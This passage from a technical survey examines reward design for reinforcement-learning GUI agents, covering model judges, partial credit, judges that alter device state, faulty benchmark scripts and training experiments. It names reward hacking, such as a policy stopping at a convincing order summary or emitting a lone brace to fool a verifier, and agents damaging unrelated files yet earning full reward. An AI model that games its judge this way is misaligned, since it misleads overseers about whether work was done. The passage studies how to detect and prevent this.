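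*Separate terms for separate tasks.* Nong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *CRAFT-GUI*, present a phone agent from Ant Group, and describe its reward as a mix of rule-based and model-judged terms. The mix turns out to be mostly a division between two kinds of training example. For an operation, the policy sees a screen and proposes one action, and its reward is

$$R_{\text{operation}} = w_{\text{tool}} R_{\text{tool}} + w_{\text{args}} R_{\text{args}} + w_f R_{\text{format}} + w_l P_{\text{length}}.$$

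Code compares the action with one that annotators recorded. $R_{\text{tool}}$ is 1 if the type of action matches, such as a tap or a swipe. $R_{\text{args}}$ is 1 if the action's details match. A tap must land on the same element, and a swipe must point within 30 degrees of the recorded direction. For typed text, the comparison combines character matching with semantic similarity, the only part that goes beyond simple rules. $R_{\text{format}}$ rewards output in the required structure, and $P_{\text{length}}$ penalizes output that is too long.

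For questions about what a screen shows, a language model compares the policy's answer with an annotated one:

$$R_{\text{understanding}} = w_s R_{\text{sem}} + w_f R_{\text{format}} + w_l P_{\text{length}}.$$

The judge supplies $R_{\text{sem}}$, and code computes the other two terms. Neither formula uses the device's final state, because the reward covers one response at a time. An agent that taps a different button leading to the same page therefore gets no credit for its arguments. A check on the final state would avoid this problem.

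Nong and colleagues found that adding the questions to the training data raised success on their own benchmark of app tasks from 73.2% to 75.7%. Adding the questions changed the data as well as the reward, so the result doesn't show what the judged term contributes.

*A model's verdicts in a formula.* In *UI-Mem*, some runs in each GRPO group receive instructions drawn from earlier attempts, and others receive none. The reward for a run $\tau$ is

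$$R(\tau) = \lambda_o\, r_{\text{outcome}} + \lambda_p\, r_{\text{progress}} + \alpha\, \mathbb{1}[\text{no guidance}]\; r_{\text{outcome}}.$$

Here $r_{\text{outcome}}$ is 1 if the task is complete, and $r_{\text{progress}}$ is the share of required states that the run reached. The last term is a bonus for succeeding without instructions.

Two models supply these values. Qwen2.5-VL-72B compares the screenshots before and after each action and describes in text what was on the screen and what the agent did. DeepSeek-V3, which reads only this text, then decides which required states the run reached and whether it completed the task. *UI-Mem* calls this second stage rule-based verification, but a language model makes both decisions. Code only counts the states, applies the weights and adds the bonus.

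Accuracy rose from 72.4% when Qwen2.5-VL-72B judged the screenshots directly to 90.0% with the two-stage version, which converts the screens to text first. Precision rose from 84.1% to 90.9%, and recall from 84.5% to 94.3%. The judge is still passive, so the improvement comes only from reading the recording more reliably.

The bonus also makes it more harmful for the models to wrongly mark an unguided run as complete. The run then receives $\lambda_o + \alpha$ rather than $\lambda_o$, so it could get the highest reward even in a group where the guided runs succeeded.

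### Partial credit and thresholds

The progress term in *UI-Mem* gives partial credit, as does any reward that averages over conditions. Failed runs can then earn a positive advantage, as with CUA-Gym's scores.

*UI-Mem* gives an example in which partial credit can reinforce an incomplete run. The task is to create a contact for Chen Yu at the company Xiaomi. With full instructions, the agent completes the task and earns 1.0. With only an outline of the steps, it saves a contact with the company but no name and earns 0.6. Without instructions, it makes no progress and earns 0. If a fourth run in the group also scores 0, the four advantages are +1.41, +0.47, −0.94 and −0.94, so the policy becomes more likely to save a contact without a name. With a pass-or-fail reward, the run that saved the nameless contact would have had an advantage of −0.58.

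Progress scores that count intermediate states can rank a failed run above a successful one. For renaming a file in the note app Markor, the three required states are that the file is selected, the rename dialog is open, and the file has its new name. An agent that opens the dialog and then gives up has reached two of them. An agent that renames the file by another route may reach only the last. DeepSeek-V3 is instructed to mark such a run as complete, so the run still earns the outcome reward, but it gets a lower progress score than the run that gave up. Completion conditions that describe only the final state avoid this problem.

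Turning partial credit back into success or failure requires a threshold. Shi and colleagues' IRA scores a run by the share of conditions that hold and counts it as a success if the score is above 0.8. With five conditions, a run that misses one scores exactly 0.8 and fails, but with six it scores 0.83 and passes. A run can miss two conditions and still pass if there are at least eleven, and three if there are at least sixteen.

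| Number of conditions | Conditions a run can miss and still pass |
|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 0 |
| 6 to 10 | 1 |
| 11 to 15 | 2 |
| 16 to 20 | 3 |

IRA generates its list of conditions after each run, so two runs of the same task can have lists of different lengths, depending on how finely the judge divides the task. If neither agent saves the file, one run might score 4 out of 5 and fail while the other scores 5 out of 6 and passes. Shi and colleagues attribute some of IRA's remaining errors to conditions that are too coarse or too fine, overly literal readings, and missed requirements that a change should persist. Writing the list once per task, before training, would at least give every run in a group the same standard.

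The threshold does compensate for the judge's mistakes on single conditions. Take a task with seven conditions and a judge that, like OpenComputer's, is right on each of them 92.2% of the time. Assuming independent errors that are equally likely in both directions, the results are as follows:

| Rule | Successful run | Run that missed one condition |
|---|---|---|
| All seven must pass | Rewarded 57% of the time | Rewarded 5% of the time |
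| Score above 0.8 | Rewarded 90% of the time | Rewarded 64% of the time |
| Pay the share of conditions | Earns 0.92 on average | Earns 0.80 on average |

With the threshold, the judge rewards most successful runs, but it also rewards nearly two thirds of the runs that missed a requirement. This is acceptable only if the missed requirement is usually unimportant, but an average gives every requirement the same weight. In the export task, "the file is a PNG" and "the file is on the desktop" each count as much as "the file shows the right slide". A builder can require all of the most important conditions, as ERP-Bench does with its constraints, and average only the rest.

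Using the share of conditions met as the reward, as OpenComputer does, avoids the threshold but gives credit for conditions that already held before the agent acted, such as "the other slides are unchanged". If three of seven conditions are of this kind, an agent that does nothing scores 3 out of 7. So does an agent that makes two of the four requested changes but damages two other things. If most runs in a group do more damage than that, the idle run gets a positive advantage and the policy learns to do nothing. Rana and Ivanov tested for this by scoring an agent that takes no action, and it received zero on all 300 tasks. They also cite a finding that such an agent passes 38% of the airline tasks in another benchmark, τ-bench. A simple remedy is to use the conditions that already hold as a gate and average only over the changes the user asked for.

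Some designs reduce partial credit as training goes on. In *Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents* (Zheng, Mo and colleagues, 2026), a language model extracts milestones from successful runs, such as "Search button clicked", and updates them when the policy finds a better route. A smaller text-matching model compares the description of each action with the next milestone and counts a match if the similarity exceeds a threshold. The agent must reach the milestones in order. In a successful run, only the steps that reach a milestone earn extra credit. In a failed run, every step earns credit equal to the share of milestones the run reached, and the steps that reached one earn a bonus.

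The reward adds milestone credit to a pass-or-fail outcome and a penalty for invalid actions. The weight on milestone credit shrinks with each pass through the training data, so the outcome gradually dominates. Normalization limits the effect of this decay, just as it limits the effect of a small weight on the judge. If every run in a group fails and no action is invalid, only milestone credit differs between steps. Dividing by the standard deviation then cancels the weight, so the advantages are the same whether the weight is 0.5 or 0.01. The decay works as intended only in groups where at least one run succeeds. To stop rewarding partial progress on a task that the policy never completes, a builder would have to set the milestone term to zero or drop the group.

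## Finding the errors that remain

A labelled sample shows how often a reward is wrong, but not why. When a judge rejects a run whose reference label is success, the judge may have misread the task, changed the evidence or failed to find it, or the label may be wrong. Each cause has its own fix, and some fixes increase other errors. For example, adding conditions for success catches more failed runs but also rejects more successful ones.

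### Conditions that don't match the task

Shi and colleagues publish six runs in which their inspecting judge, IRA, using GPT-5.5, disagreed with the benchmark's script. Most disagreements come from conditions that didn't fit the request. In the table, a score of 0.67 counts as a failure.

| Request | IRA | Script | What they disagreed about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror a figure in the image editor GIMP | 1 | Fail | The agent flipped the figure but didn't save it |
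| Have Chrome warn about unsafe websites | 1 | Fail | The agent left Standard protection on, and the script requires Enhanced |
| Make Solarized Dark the terminal's permanent theme | 0 | Pass | The terminal had a dark theme with a different palette |
| Show a VLC video full screen | 0 | Pass | Playback controls were visible over the video |
| Bold the text on slide 1 and format its title | 0.67 | Pass | A second text box wasn't bold |
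| Put an image in the top-left corner of slide 2 | 0.67 | Pass | The image sat 1 cm too high |

In the GIMP run, the agent stopped with the save dialog still open. IRA found an "Undo Flip Layer" entry and concluded that the flip had happened. It also noted that the instruction didn't mention saving, and its prompt forbids adding requirements beyond the instruction.

Requiring every change to be saved would fix this case but cause an error in another. In the run where the agent filled in the recipients of an e-mail, a dialog reported that Thunderbird couldn't save the draft. IRA ignored the dialog because the user had only asked for the recipients, and Shi and colleagues present that verdict as correct. The list of conditions therefore has to specify for each task whether saving is required. One of the example lists that Zhizhou Wang and colleagues give to prompted judges requires the file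 to be saved, although the instruction asks for speaker notes without mentioning saving.

In some of the other cases, the instruction supports IRA's judgment. The user named Solarized Dark, but the script accepts any dark theme. The user asked for the text on slide 1 to be bold, and some of it wasn't. The user never mentioned Enhanced protection in the Chrome request. Shi and colleagues count all of these as IRA's errors, but a person with only the instruction could reasonably agree with IRA.

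To find tasks like these, a builder can have the judge write its list of conditions five times from the instruction alone. If saving appears in three of the five lists, the instruction is unclear about whether the agent must save, and the verdict depends on which list the judge writes. For generated tasks, the easiest remedy is to change the instruction, such as by adding "and save it under the same name". If the wording has to stay, a person can choose one reading and use the same list for every run of the task.

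### Verification that changes the state

IRA spent its first three steps in the GIMP run trying to dismiss the save dialog so it could see the picture. The open dialog was evidence that the agent hadn't finished saving. If IRA had accidentally clicked the save button instead, it could have completed the task for the agent, and a later check of the file might have passed.

On GUI-RewardBench, where the script labels each run only after the judge has finished, the number of successes differs between judges. The last column is calculated from the tool-use figures that Shi and colleagues report.

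| Judge | Successes the script counted afterwards | Difference from passive judges | Interface actions per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the four passive judges | 171 | | 0 |
| IRA with GPT-5.4 | 164 | −7 | about 0.3 |
| IRA with Qwen3.6 | 157 | −14 | about 3.7 |
| IRA with GPT-5.5 | 152 | −19 | about 0.15 |

The simplest explanation is that IRA spoiled between 4% and 11% of the successful runs by inspecting them. But clicking is unlikely to be the main cause, because GPT-5.5 used the interface least and had the largest drop. Shell commands can also change files, although most of the published ones only read them. Shi and colleagues name other possible causes, including imperfect replays, applications that finish their work at different times, and the network. If each of the four passive judges had its own set of replays, their identical counts would suggest that replays are stable.

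IRA's 86.9% accuracy with GPT-5.5 may be too high, depending on what caused the drop. If replay differences caused all of it, IRA judged runs that had really failed, and the figure stands. If instead all 19 runs were successes until IRA changed them, and no other labels changed, IRA must have rejected at least 11 of the 19, because it approved only 8 of the runs that the script labelled as failures. Its accuracy against labels recorded before it acted would then be between 81.0% and 86.0%. That is still higher than the best passive judge's 78.8%, but possibly by only about two points.

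Labelling a run after the judge has probed it is especially risky when the labels train the judge. A judge that breaks a successful run and then rejects it would be rewarded for agreeing with the script. Zhizhou Wang and colleagues avoid this by recording the script's verdict before any probing.

A builder can measure the effect by running the script before and after the judge inspects a run. A control replay, left untouched for the same length of time, shows how many labels change without a judge. Only changes beyond that number are due to the judge.

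A hybrid reward can avoid this by running the state check and storing its verdict before the judge gets access. Restricting what the judge can do also helps. VeriCUA's desktop prompt instructs the probe not to save, delete or edit anything. When VAGEN inspects the same device several times, Cui and colleagues also use a language model to decide whether an operation would alter important evidence. Accuracy was only slightly lower without these restrictions, so harmful changes were probably rare. But neither a prompt nor a second model can guarantee that nothing changes, and VAGEN made 920 shell calls while judging Claude's runs. Cui and colleagues recommend a sandbox with limited permissions.

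### Evidence that the judge didn't find

IRA marks a condition as met only when it finds explicit evidence, so a correct run fails whenever the judge checks the wrong place.

Sometimes the judge relies on screenshots when it could check the system state. In the VLC full-screen case, IRA compared only the first and last screenshots and took the playback controls as proof that the video was still in a window, but VLC also shows them temporarily in full-screen mode. The script compared the size of VLC's window with the size of the screen, which IRA could have done with a shell command.

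In VeriCUA's Presenter Console example, by contrast, the judge requested the right evidence but didn't specify where to find it. VAGEN's published example, the Do Not Disturb run, can't show this error because the run had failed, so giving up early would have produced the same reward.

Zhizhou Wang and colleagues logged the judge's decisions while they trained two agents, one with rewards from the prompted judge and one with rewards from the trained judge:

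| | Prompted judge | Trained judge |
|---|---|---|
| Requests that failed to reach the probe | 16.6% | 3.2% |
| Verdicts left unresolved | 1.9% | 0.4% |
| False-negative rate | 10.0% | 4.6% |

Both judges used the same probe, so the trained judge probably missed fewer successes partly because it made requests that the probe could carry out. The comparison isn't exact, because the two agents changed differently during training and produced different runs.

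VeriCUA's unresolved status lets the judge keep probing, but the agent gets a reward only if the final verdict is success. If the verdict is still uncertain when the probing budget runs out, the agent gets 0, as it would for a failure. To keep uncertain runs from being scored this way, the training code would have to leave them out of their groups.

Final states known to be correct are a good test of the judge. Pipelines that generate checks already build a reference state for each task, and the judge should pass every one. When it doesn't, the builder can tell it where the evidence is and run it again. If the judge then passes the state, its search was at fault, and if it still fails the state, the conditions are the more likely cause.

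Naming the location in the condition can prevent some of these errors, as it did for Presenter Console. If the probe returns no screenshots, VeriCUA has the judge decide from the latest screenshots of the agent's run, so an empty search doesn't automatically count against the agent. This fallback works when the result was visible in those screenshots, but it can't help with a hidden file.

### Reference labels that are wrong

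Most agreement figures for these judges use a benchmark's scripts as ground truth. In their audit, Cui and colleagues measured how often OSWorld-Verified's scripts reject successful runs.

| Agent | Successes according to scripts | Successes according to people | Share of successes that scripts rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 202 of 361 | 236 | 14% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 81 of 361 | 102 to 111 | 21% to 27% |

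The human count for UI-TARS is a range because it has to be calculated from the precision and recall of each judge, and the published figures don't all give the same total. These errors remained after the corrections that produced OSWorld-Verified.

Besides the Chrome and "Mount Huashan" cases, Cui and colleagues report a case of ambiguous wording. The agent had to add a column to a table in columns A and B. It used column D, but the script read only column C. Whether this counts as success is debatable, since it leaves column C empty.

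The human labels also have limits. The two annotators reviewed only runs that the scripts had marked as failures, so they presumably knew the verdict they were checking. One identified 37 successes and the other 35, and they agreed on 34. Cui and colleagues describe a review of recorded runs and don't mention anyone inspecting the files, so the annotators could have counted a run with a hidden fault as a success.

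Because the scripts tend to err by rejecting successes, they make a good judge look lenient. On Claude's runs, VAGEN's precision was 79.2% against the scripts and 94.0% against human judgments, while its recall hardly changed. A judge that seems to approve too many failures may therefore be approving successes that the scripts reject. Scripts can also make the opposite error. In the Solarized Dark task, the script passes a terminal that doesn't have the theme the user asked for.

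Faulty labels also limit the agreement a judge can reach. Since the scripts were wrong on 9.4% of Claude's runs, even a perfect judge would agree with them only 90.6% of the time. More generally, if scripts are wrong on a share $e$ of runs and a judge has true accuracy $a$, then with independent errors their agreement is

$$A = a(1-e) + (1-a)e, \qquad \text{so} \qquad a = \frac{A-e}{1-2e}.$$

VAGEN agreed with the scripts on 83.1% of Claude's runs. The formula gives a true accuracy of 90.8%, fairly close to the 92.9% that Cui and colleagues measured against human judgments. The formula is unreliable for a judge trained on the same scripts, because that judge may have learned some of their mistakes.

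The labelling routine for generated checks also gives an estimate of $e$ if the labellers see neither verdict. A confirmed script error can be fixed by widening the set of accepted results or clarifying the instruction. Runs labelled by the old script then need new labels, especially if a judge will train on them.

### Outcomes that neither verifier can reach

Published accuracy figures give little evidence of accuracy on tasks that depend on the state of remote servers, because Cui and colleagues left out OSWorld's Google Drive tasks, and Zhizhou Wang and colleagues left out all OSWorld tasks that need Google Drive or network access. An inspecting judge can open the app and read what the server returns. Cui and colleagues' example is checking a shop's order page to see whether an agent has bought a book. That page may be out of date or show only part of the order. If the agent chose the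 wrong delivery address and the page doesn't display it, both a local check and the judge will miss the error.

A builder can estimate how often this happens by testing the judge on a self-hosted app. The judge works only through the app, as it would with a commercial one, while a script reads the server's database. The rate at which they disagree gives an error rate for judging through the app, although commercial apps may hide different things. For important tasks, the builder can fix the problem by training on the self-hosted app. Otherwise, the judge should reload the page before deciding and return an environment error if it can't connect.

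Damage that the list of conditions doesn't cover is a different problem, because a verifier could often detect it but isn't required to check for it. VeriCUA's prompt limits the judge to requirements from the user's task, much as IRA's does. An agent that deletes a slide while exporting `res.png` can therefore earn a full reward.

A builder can find unintended changes by comparing the whole device before and after a run, including files, settings and application databases. Many things, such as logs and caches, change even if the agent does nothing, so the comparison can ignore changes that also appear in an idle run of the same length. Any remaining changes that aren't part of the task are worth inspecting. If a run alters files that the task should never touch, the builder can give it zero reward.

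### A policy that learns what the judge accepts

When code scores some tasks and a passive judge scores others, the policy can learn to exploit the judge without identifying which verifier scores each task. If a convincing last screen earns a reward on one kind of task, such as orders in a shopping app, the policy can learn to produce that screen without finishing the work, while it continues to complete the tasks that code checks. In mathematics, Huang and colleagues' policy learned to output a lone opening brace, which could satisfy a model verifier. A GUI policy might learn to stop at an order summary that looks like a confirmation.

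The judge's pass rate would rise whether the policy was improving or had found a way to fool the judge, so a second verifier is needed to tell which has happened. Zhizhou Wang and colleagues compared the judge's verdicts with the scripts throughout agent training. The trained judge agreed with the scripts more often than the prompted judge did. Its lead was 4.2 points during the first half and shrank to 3.2 points during the second. Wang and colleagues also report false negatives, but not the share of failed runs that earned a reward, which would rise if the policy were exploiting the judge.

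A builder can apply the same method to a mixed pool of tasks. On some tasks that have reliable state checks, the judge supplies the reward and the check's result is only logged. If the check supplied the reward, the policy would have no incentive to fool the judge on those tasks, and the test would miss that behavior. The tasks should resemble the ones that only a judge can score.

Builders should track the share of the judge's passes that the check rejects. If it rises from 10% of 200 passes to 20% of another 200, the standard error of the difference is about 3.5 points, so the rise is unlikely to be chance. People should then read some of the rejected runs, because the policy may have found a valid route that the check doesn't accept. If the runs show a trick, the builder can add a gate that blocks it or give those tasks to an inspecting judge. Resuming from a checkpoint saved before the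 rise also undoes what the policy has learned since.

### Symptoms, tests and remedies

| Cause | Symptom | Test | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions don't match the task | Verdicts change with the wording of the list | Write the list several times from the instruction alone | Clarify the instruction or fix one list per task |
| Verification changes the state | The script's verdict differs before and after inspection | Compare with a replay that no judge touches | Run the check first and restrict the judge's permissions |
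| Judge doesn't find the evidence | The judge rejects correct runs after a short or fruitless search | Run the judge on reference states, with and without a hint | Name the location and leave unresolved runs out of the group |
| Reference labels are wrong | People uphold many of the judge's apparent false positives | Label a random sample without showing either verdict | Repair the script and relabel its runs |
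| Outcome is on a remote server | The app's screen and the server's records disagree | Judge a self-hosted app through its interface and compare with its database | Train on self-hosted apps, or reload before judging |
| Agent damages something else | Every condition holds, but unrelated files have changed | Compare the device before and after, and subtract the changes from an idle run | Use the comparison as a gate |
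| Policy exploits the judge | The check rejects a growing share of the judge's passes | Reward some checkable tasks with the judge and log the check silently | Add a gate, change the judge and return to an earlier checkpoint |

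## Testing the reward by training an agent on it

Most accuracy figures for these verifiers come from stored runs, so they measure the verifier's errors on one agent at one moment. During training, the agent changes towards whatever the verifier rewards.

### Why stored runs aren't enough

Suppose an agent's attempts at shopping tasks end in one of three ways. In 2% it places the order. In 10% it stops at a convincing order summary, which the verifier always passes by mistake. In the other 88% it fails in ways that the verifier rejects. If training makes both rewarded outcomes more common by the same factor, the verifier's agreement with the truth collapses:

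| Stage | Real successes | Failures the verifier passes | Failures it rejects | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2% | 10% | 88% | 90% |
| During training | 10% | 50% | 40% | 50% |
| End of training | 17% | 83% | 0% | 17% |

The verifier stayed the same throughout training, but the runs it judged correctly became less common and the runs it misjudged became more common. The real success rate also rose, from 2% to 17%, so a builder who only checked whether the agent had improved would have missed the problem.

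A second verifier might be wrong on a random tenth of all runs, whatever the agent did. Its agreement on the stored runs is also 90%, so agreement alone can't distinguish it from the first verifier. But it gives a success an average reward of 0.9 and a failure 0.1, so the policy moves towards real success.

Training can also hide a check's false rejections. If a check rejects correct runs that change a setting through the shell, the policy stops using the shell. Agreement then rises, although the check has not improved and the agent has lost a method that worked.

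Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a verifier for mathematics that scored better than the original on stored answers, but training with it produced a worse policy. Cui and colleagues use VAGEN's confidence labels to choose between finished attempts. Using verdicts this way doesn't test for the same problem, because the agent never learns from them.

### IRA against the benchmark's own scripts

The direct test is to train the same agent twice and change only the reward. Shi and colleagues did this with IRA, their inspecting judge, and added a third setting with different tasks. They used the training method of DART, a 2025 system for training GUI agents with reinforcement learning.

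| Training tasks | Reward | OSWorld success after training |
|---|---|---|
| OSWorld tasks | OSWorld's scripts | 34.9% |
| OSWorld tasks | IRA | 34.0% |
| Generated tasks without scripts | IRA | 33.5% |

If the test covered all 369 OSWorld tasks, IRA's agent completed about three fewer tasks than the script-trained one, and the agent trained on generated tasks completed about five fewer. These gaps could be noise. When Lv and colleagues ran their own trained agents through OSWorld four times, the overall score had a standard deviation of 0.5 to 1.2 points. Training runs with different random seeds would probably differ by more than that, and Shi and colleagues report no repeated runs, so IRA could be slightly worse than the scripts, equal to them or slightly better.

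A bigger gap in the evidence is the agent's score before training, which Shi and colleagues don't give. If training barely changed the agent, all three rewards would lead to similar scores however good they were. The useful quantity is the share of the script-trained agent's gain that the judge-trained agent keeps:

$$g = \frac{s_{\text{judge}} - s_0}{s_{\text{script}} - s_0}$$

Here $s_0$ is the untrained agent's score, and the other two are the scores after training with each reward. The table shows how much the answer depends on $s_0$.

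| Assumed score before training | Gain kept with IRA on OSWorld tasks | Gain kept with IRA on generated tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 94% | 91% |
| 30% | 82% | 71% |
| 33% | 53% | 26% |

Lv and colleagues list DART's own 7-billion-parameter agent at 42.1% on OSWorld, well above all three scores. The agent in this experiment may have started from a weaker model, trained for less time or been tested under different settings.

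The training and test tasks may also overlap, since the first two settings train and test on OSWorld and Shi and colleagues describe no split. If they do, the first two scores partly reflect practice on the test tasks, and coming within 1.4 points of them by training on generated tasks would be a good result. But the generated tasks are less new than the label "out-of-distribution" suggests. They reuse the starting states of existing tasks, some of them from OSWorld, so the agent may have practised on files and application settings that also appear in the test.

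The script-trained agent may also have an advantage because similar scripts score the test. In the Chrome example from the previous section, an agent trained on the script can learn to pick Enhanced protection, while an agent trained on IRA, which accepts Standard, has no incentive to. This part of the gap would come from a quirk of the script, and people might not count it against IRA.

If the agent did improve substantially, the experiment suggests that training can tolerate a fair number of wrong rewards. Shi and colleagues ran IRA on the open-weights model Qwen3.6, which accepted 79.6% of successful runs and 9.8% of failed ones on their benchmark. At those rates, about one reward in five would go to a failed run for an agent that succeeds 34% of the time.

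### VeriCUA against two other judges

Zhizhou Wang and colleagues report the agent's score before training and separate the held-out tasks, which makes their experiment easier to interpret. They trained a 4-billion-parameter agent, Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking, on 206 single-application OSWorld tasks. The agent had up to 30 steps per run, and each update used eight tasks with eight runs per task. The training runs differed only in the source of the reward, which was ZeroGUI's passive judge, VeriCUA with its untrained judge, or VeriCUA with its trained judge.

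The test uses Pass@4, the share of tasks that the agent completes at least once in four attempts. It covers the 206 training tasks and 74 tasks that involve several applications, which the agent had not practised. The published percentages convert into these numbers of tasks:

| Reward during training | Training tasks solved, of 206 | Held-out tasks solved, of 74 | All tasks solved, of 280 | Overall Pass@4 |
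|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained agent) | 110 | 13 | 123 | 43.93% |
| ZeroGUI's judge | 112 | 15 | 127 | 45.36% |
| VeriCUA, untrained judge | 113 | 15 | 128 | 45.71% |
| VeriCUA, trained judge | 115 | 17 | 132 | 47.14% |

The headline gains of 3.21 points overall (nine tasks) and 5.40 points on held-out tasks (four tasks) are relative to the untrained agent. Overall, the agent trained on the trained judge's reward scored 1.78 points (five tasks) higher than the one trained on ZeroGUI's reward and 1.43 points (four tasks) higher than the one trained on the untrained judge's reward. On the held-out tasks, it was two tasks ahead of both.

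A lead of four tasks is weak evidence even in the most favourable case, where the better agent solved every task the other solved and four more. Two equally good agents that differed on four tasks would split them that unevenly about one time in eight. Zhizhou Wang and colleagues also don't report repeated training runs. The results fall in the same order as the three judges' agreement with OSWorld's scripts, but the first two agents are only one task apart.

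Pass@4 also shows only part of what training changed. If the agent's success rate on a task rises from 5% to 15%, the chance that the task counts as solved rises from 19% to 48%. An increase from 50% to 90% matters much more to a user, but it raises that chance only from 94% to almost 100%. Pass@4 therefore mostly detects tasks that the agent has begun to complete occasionally. Average success on a single attempt would show whether the agent had become reliable.

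Judging may also have been easier here than it would be in practice, because the 280 OSWorld tasks the judge trained on may be the same 280 used to test the agent. Builders need a learned judge mainly for tasks without state checks, and the judge can't be trained on those in the same way.

#### What the judge did during the agent's training

In the logs from agent training, the trained inspecting judge requested a probe in only 4.28% of its decisions and the untrained one in 5.70%. More than 90% of the decisions therefore relied on the recorded screenshots alone, so the experiment is better evidence about VeriCUA as a passive judge than about the value of operating the device.

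The missing figure for false positives can also be estimated from the logs. The trained judge agreed with the scripts on 81.4% of runs. Missed successes account for at most 4.6% of runs and unresolved verdicts for 0.4%, so the remaining 13.6% or more should be failed runs that earned a reward. The same calculation gives at least 10.3% for the untrained judge. Even if half of all runs had succeeded, more than one in five of the trained judge's rewards would have gone to a failure. The trained judge was clearly better at recognizing successes, but these figures don't show that it was any stricter with failures.

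Training the same agent on a script reward would also have been useful, since OSWorld has scripts for these tasks. Readers could then tell whether nine extra tasks are most of what the agent could have learned from the same number of runs or only a small part.

### What ScaleCUA's 68.7% says about its reward

In other published results, training brought much larger gains, but the reward was one of several changes. For ScaleCUA, Lv and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on VeriGen's tasks for up to 1,000 steps, each with 32 tasks and eight runs per task. The trained model scored 68.7% on OSWorld. They report a gain of 26.9 points, measured from the 41.8% in the model's technical report. The untrained model scored 43.9% in their ablation, which makes the gain 24.8 points.

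They also removed one component at a time:

| Version of ScaleCUA | OSWorld success | Difference from the full system |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 68.7% | |
| Without tasks built from the model's own earlier runs | 64.6% | −4.1 |
| Without the sampler that favours tasks of medium difficulty | 63.7% | −5.0 |
| Without the sliding window of recent screenshots | 62.2% | −6.5 |
| Without any generated tasks (untrained model) | 43.9% | −24.8 |

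None of these rows isolates the effect of the reward. Without VeriGen, there are no tasks or checks, so no training happens. Lv and colleagues also plot OSWorld performance against the number of generated tasks, using the same training pipeline. Each added task comes with its own check, so the curve measures the effect of adding tasks and can't show what more accurate checks would add.

The table also shows that changing only the task sampler moved the score by 5 points, more than five times the gap between IRA and the scripts. In a separate test, the agent succeeded on its first attempt 56.4% of the time with one recent screenshot in its context, 58.9% with five and 56.8% with fifteen. An experiment on rewards has to hold all of these settings fixed, or they will outweigh the effect of the reward.

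ScaleCUA's result shows that an agent can learn a great deal from imperfect generated checks. In the experts' audit, the checks had passed half of the failed runs on OSWorld applications. If the policy had mainly learned to exploit such errors, its OSWorld score would have suffered, because OSWorld scores runs with its own scripts. Lv and colleagues also looked for copied test tasks among 1,049 of the training tasks. They found no identical instructions, two near-duplicates and 22 tasks that reused one of OSWorld's check functions. They didn't count a shared starting point as overlap, so the agent may still have practised on the same files or settings as in the test tasks.

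We don't yet know how much the wrong checks hurt the trained agent's score. Two other models that Lv and colleagues trained in the same way ended close to Qwen3.5-9B, at 66.5% and 67.7%, although one of them, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, had started at 33.9%. Something the three training runs share may be limiting the final score. It could be the checks, the tasks, the step limit or the length of training. Repairing the checks and retraining on the same tasks would test whether the checks are responsible.

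### What MAI-UI's scores say about a hybrid reward

MAI-UI, which divides its training tasks between state checks and a model judge, is the closest example of the reward that this kind of builder needs. Zhou and colleagues built it on Qwen3-VL models and report large improvements on the 116 tasks of AndroidWorld:

| Model size (parameters) | Qwen3-VL | MAI-UI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 36.4% | 49.1% | +12.7 |
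| 8 billion | 47.6% | 70.7% | +23.1 |
| 32 billion | 57.3% | 73.3% | +16.0 |
| 235 billion | 63.7% | 76.7% | +13.0 |

Only the last of the four training stages uses the hybrid reward. The first three are supervised training on locating screen elements, supervised training on phone tasks, and reinforcement learning on locating elements. The two largest models also trained on additional runs from real use. The second stage already used a model judge, which decided which automatically generated runs to keep and cut failed ones off at the first mistake. The differences in the table therefore reflect much more than the reward.

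For the online stage, Zhou and colleagues attribute 5.2 points to running 512 environments in parallel instead of 32, and 4.3 points to allowing 50 steps per run instead of 15. On AndroidWorld, these gains would be six and five tasks. The agent kept improving as it got more or longer practice with this reward, which is some evidence that the reward encourages the right behavior. The gains don't show whether the 83% agreement with people was good enough, or whether the judged tasks helped at all.

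The scores on MobileWorld, the team's own benchmark, also need caution because the agent trained in some of the same apps, including Mattermost, Mastodon and the shopping app Mall4Uni. Even if the tasks are all different, AndroidWorld is the fairer test of how well the training carries over, although some of its apps may also have been in the training environment.

### A test protocol

A builder who has a judge and some state checks usually has to decide whether to train on the tasks that have no usable check, using the judge's rewards, or leave them out. This is a narrower question than whether the judge is as good as a script. The following experiment answers it on tasks where the true outcome can be checked.

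The test uses tasks that have audited state checks, divided into two sets, A and B. Set B should contain the tasks that most resemble those only a judge can score, and in one arm of the experiment the training code ignores the checks for these tasks.

| Arm | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained agent | | |
| Checks only | State checks | Not used |
| Hybrid | State checks | Judge |
| Checks everywhere | State checks | State checks |

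All arms start from the same model, and the trained arms use the same number of runs, step limit and learning settings. The hybrid arm's lead over the checks-only arm shows how much the judged tasks help, and its gap to the checks-everywhere arm shows how much the judge's errors lower the score. If the hybrid arm scores lower than the checks-only arm, the builder should leave out the judged tasks or improve the judge before using them. The untrained agent's score shows whether training changed the score enough for these comparisons to be informative.

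#### How many training runs

Each arm needs several training runs with different seeds. To decide how many, the builder has to measure how much the results vary between seeds. For example, the final score might vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 2 points, and repeating the test might add another 1 point.

| Training runs per arm | Approximate 95% margin on the difference between two arms |
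|---|---|
| 1 | ±6.2 points |
| 3 | ±3.6 points |
| 5 | ±2.8 points |
| 10 | ±2.0 points |

With one run per arm, a 0.9-point gap like the one between IRA and the scripts would be uninformative. Five runs would reliably show only differences larger than about 3 points. Before training, the builder should determine how large a difference would change the decision, then choose the number of runs accordingly.

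#### Held-out tasks and their verifier

The test tasks should include applications that none of the arms trained on. A search for overlap between training and test tasks should compare instructions and check functions, as Lv and colleagues did, and also the starting files and settings.

The verifier that scores the test shouldn't be one that supplied rewards, because an agent can gain points by learning that verifier's quirks. Separately written checks would work, and human labels are the safest choice for a final comparison. People can label runs from all the arms in random order, without knowing which arm produced them. The results should include the average success rate on a single attempt as well as any Pass@4 figure.

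#### Auditing the runs that earned a reward

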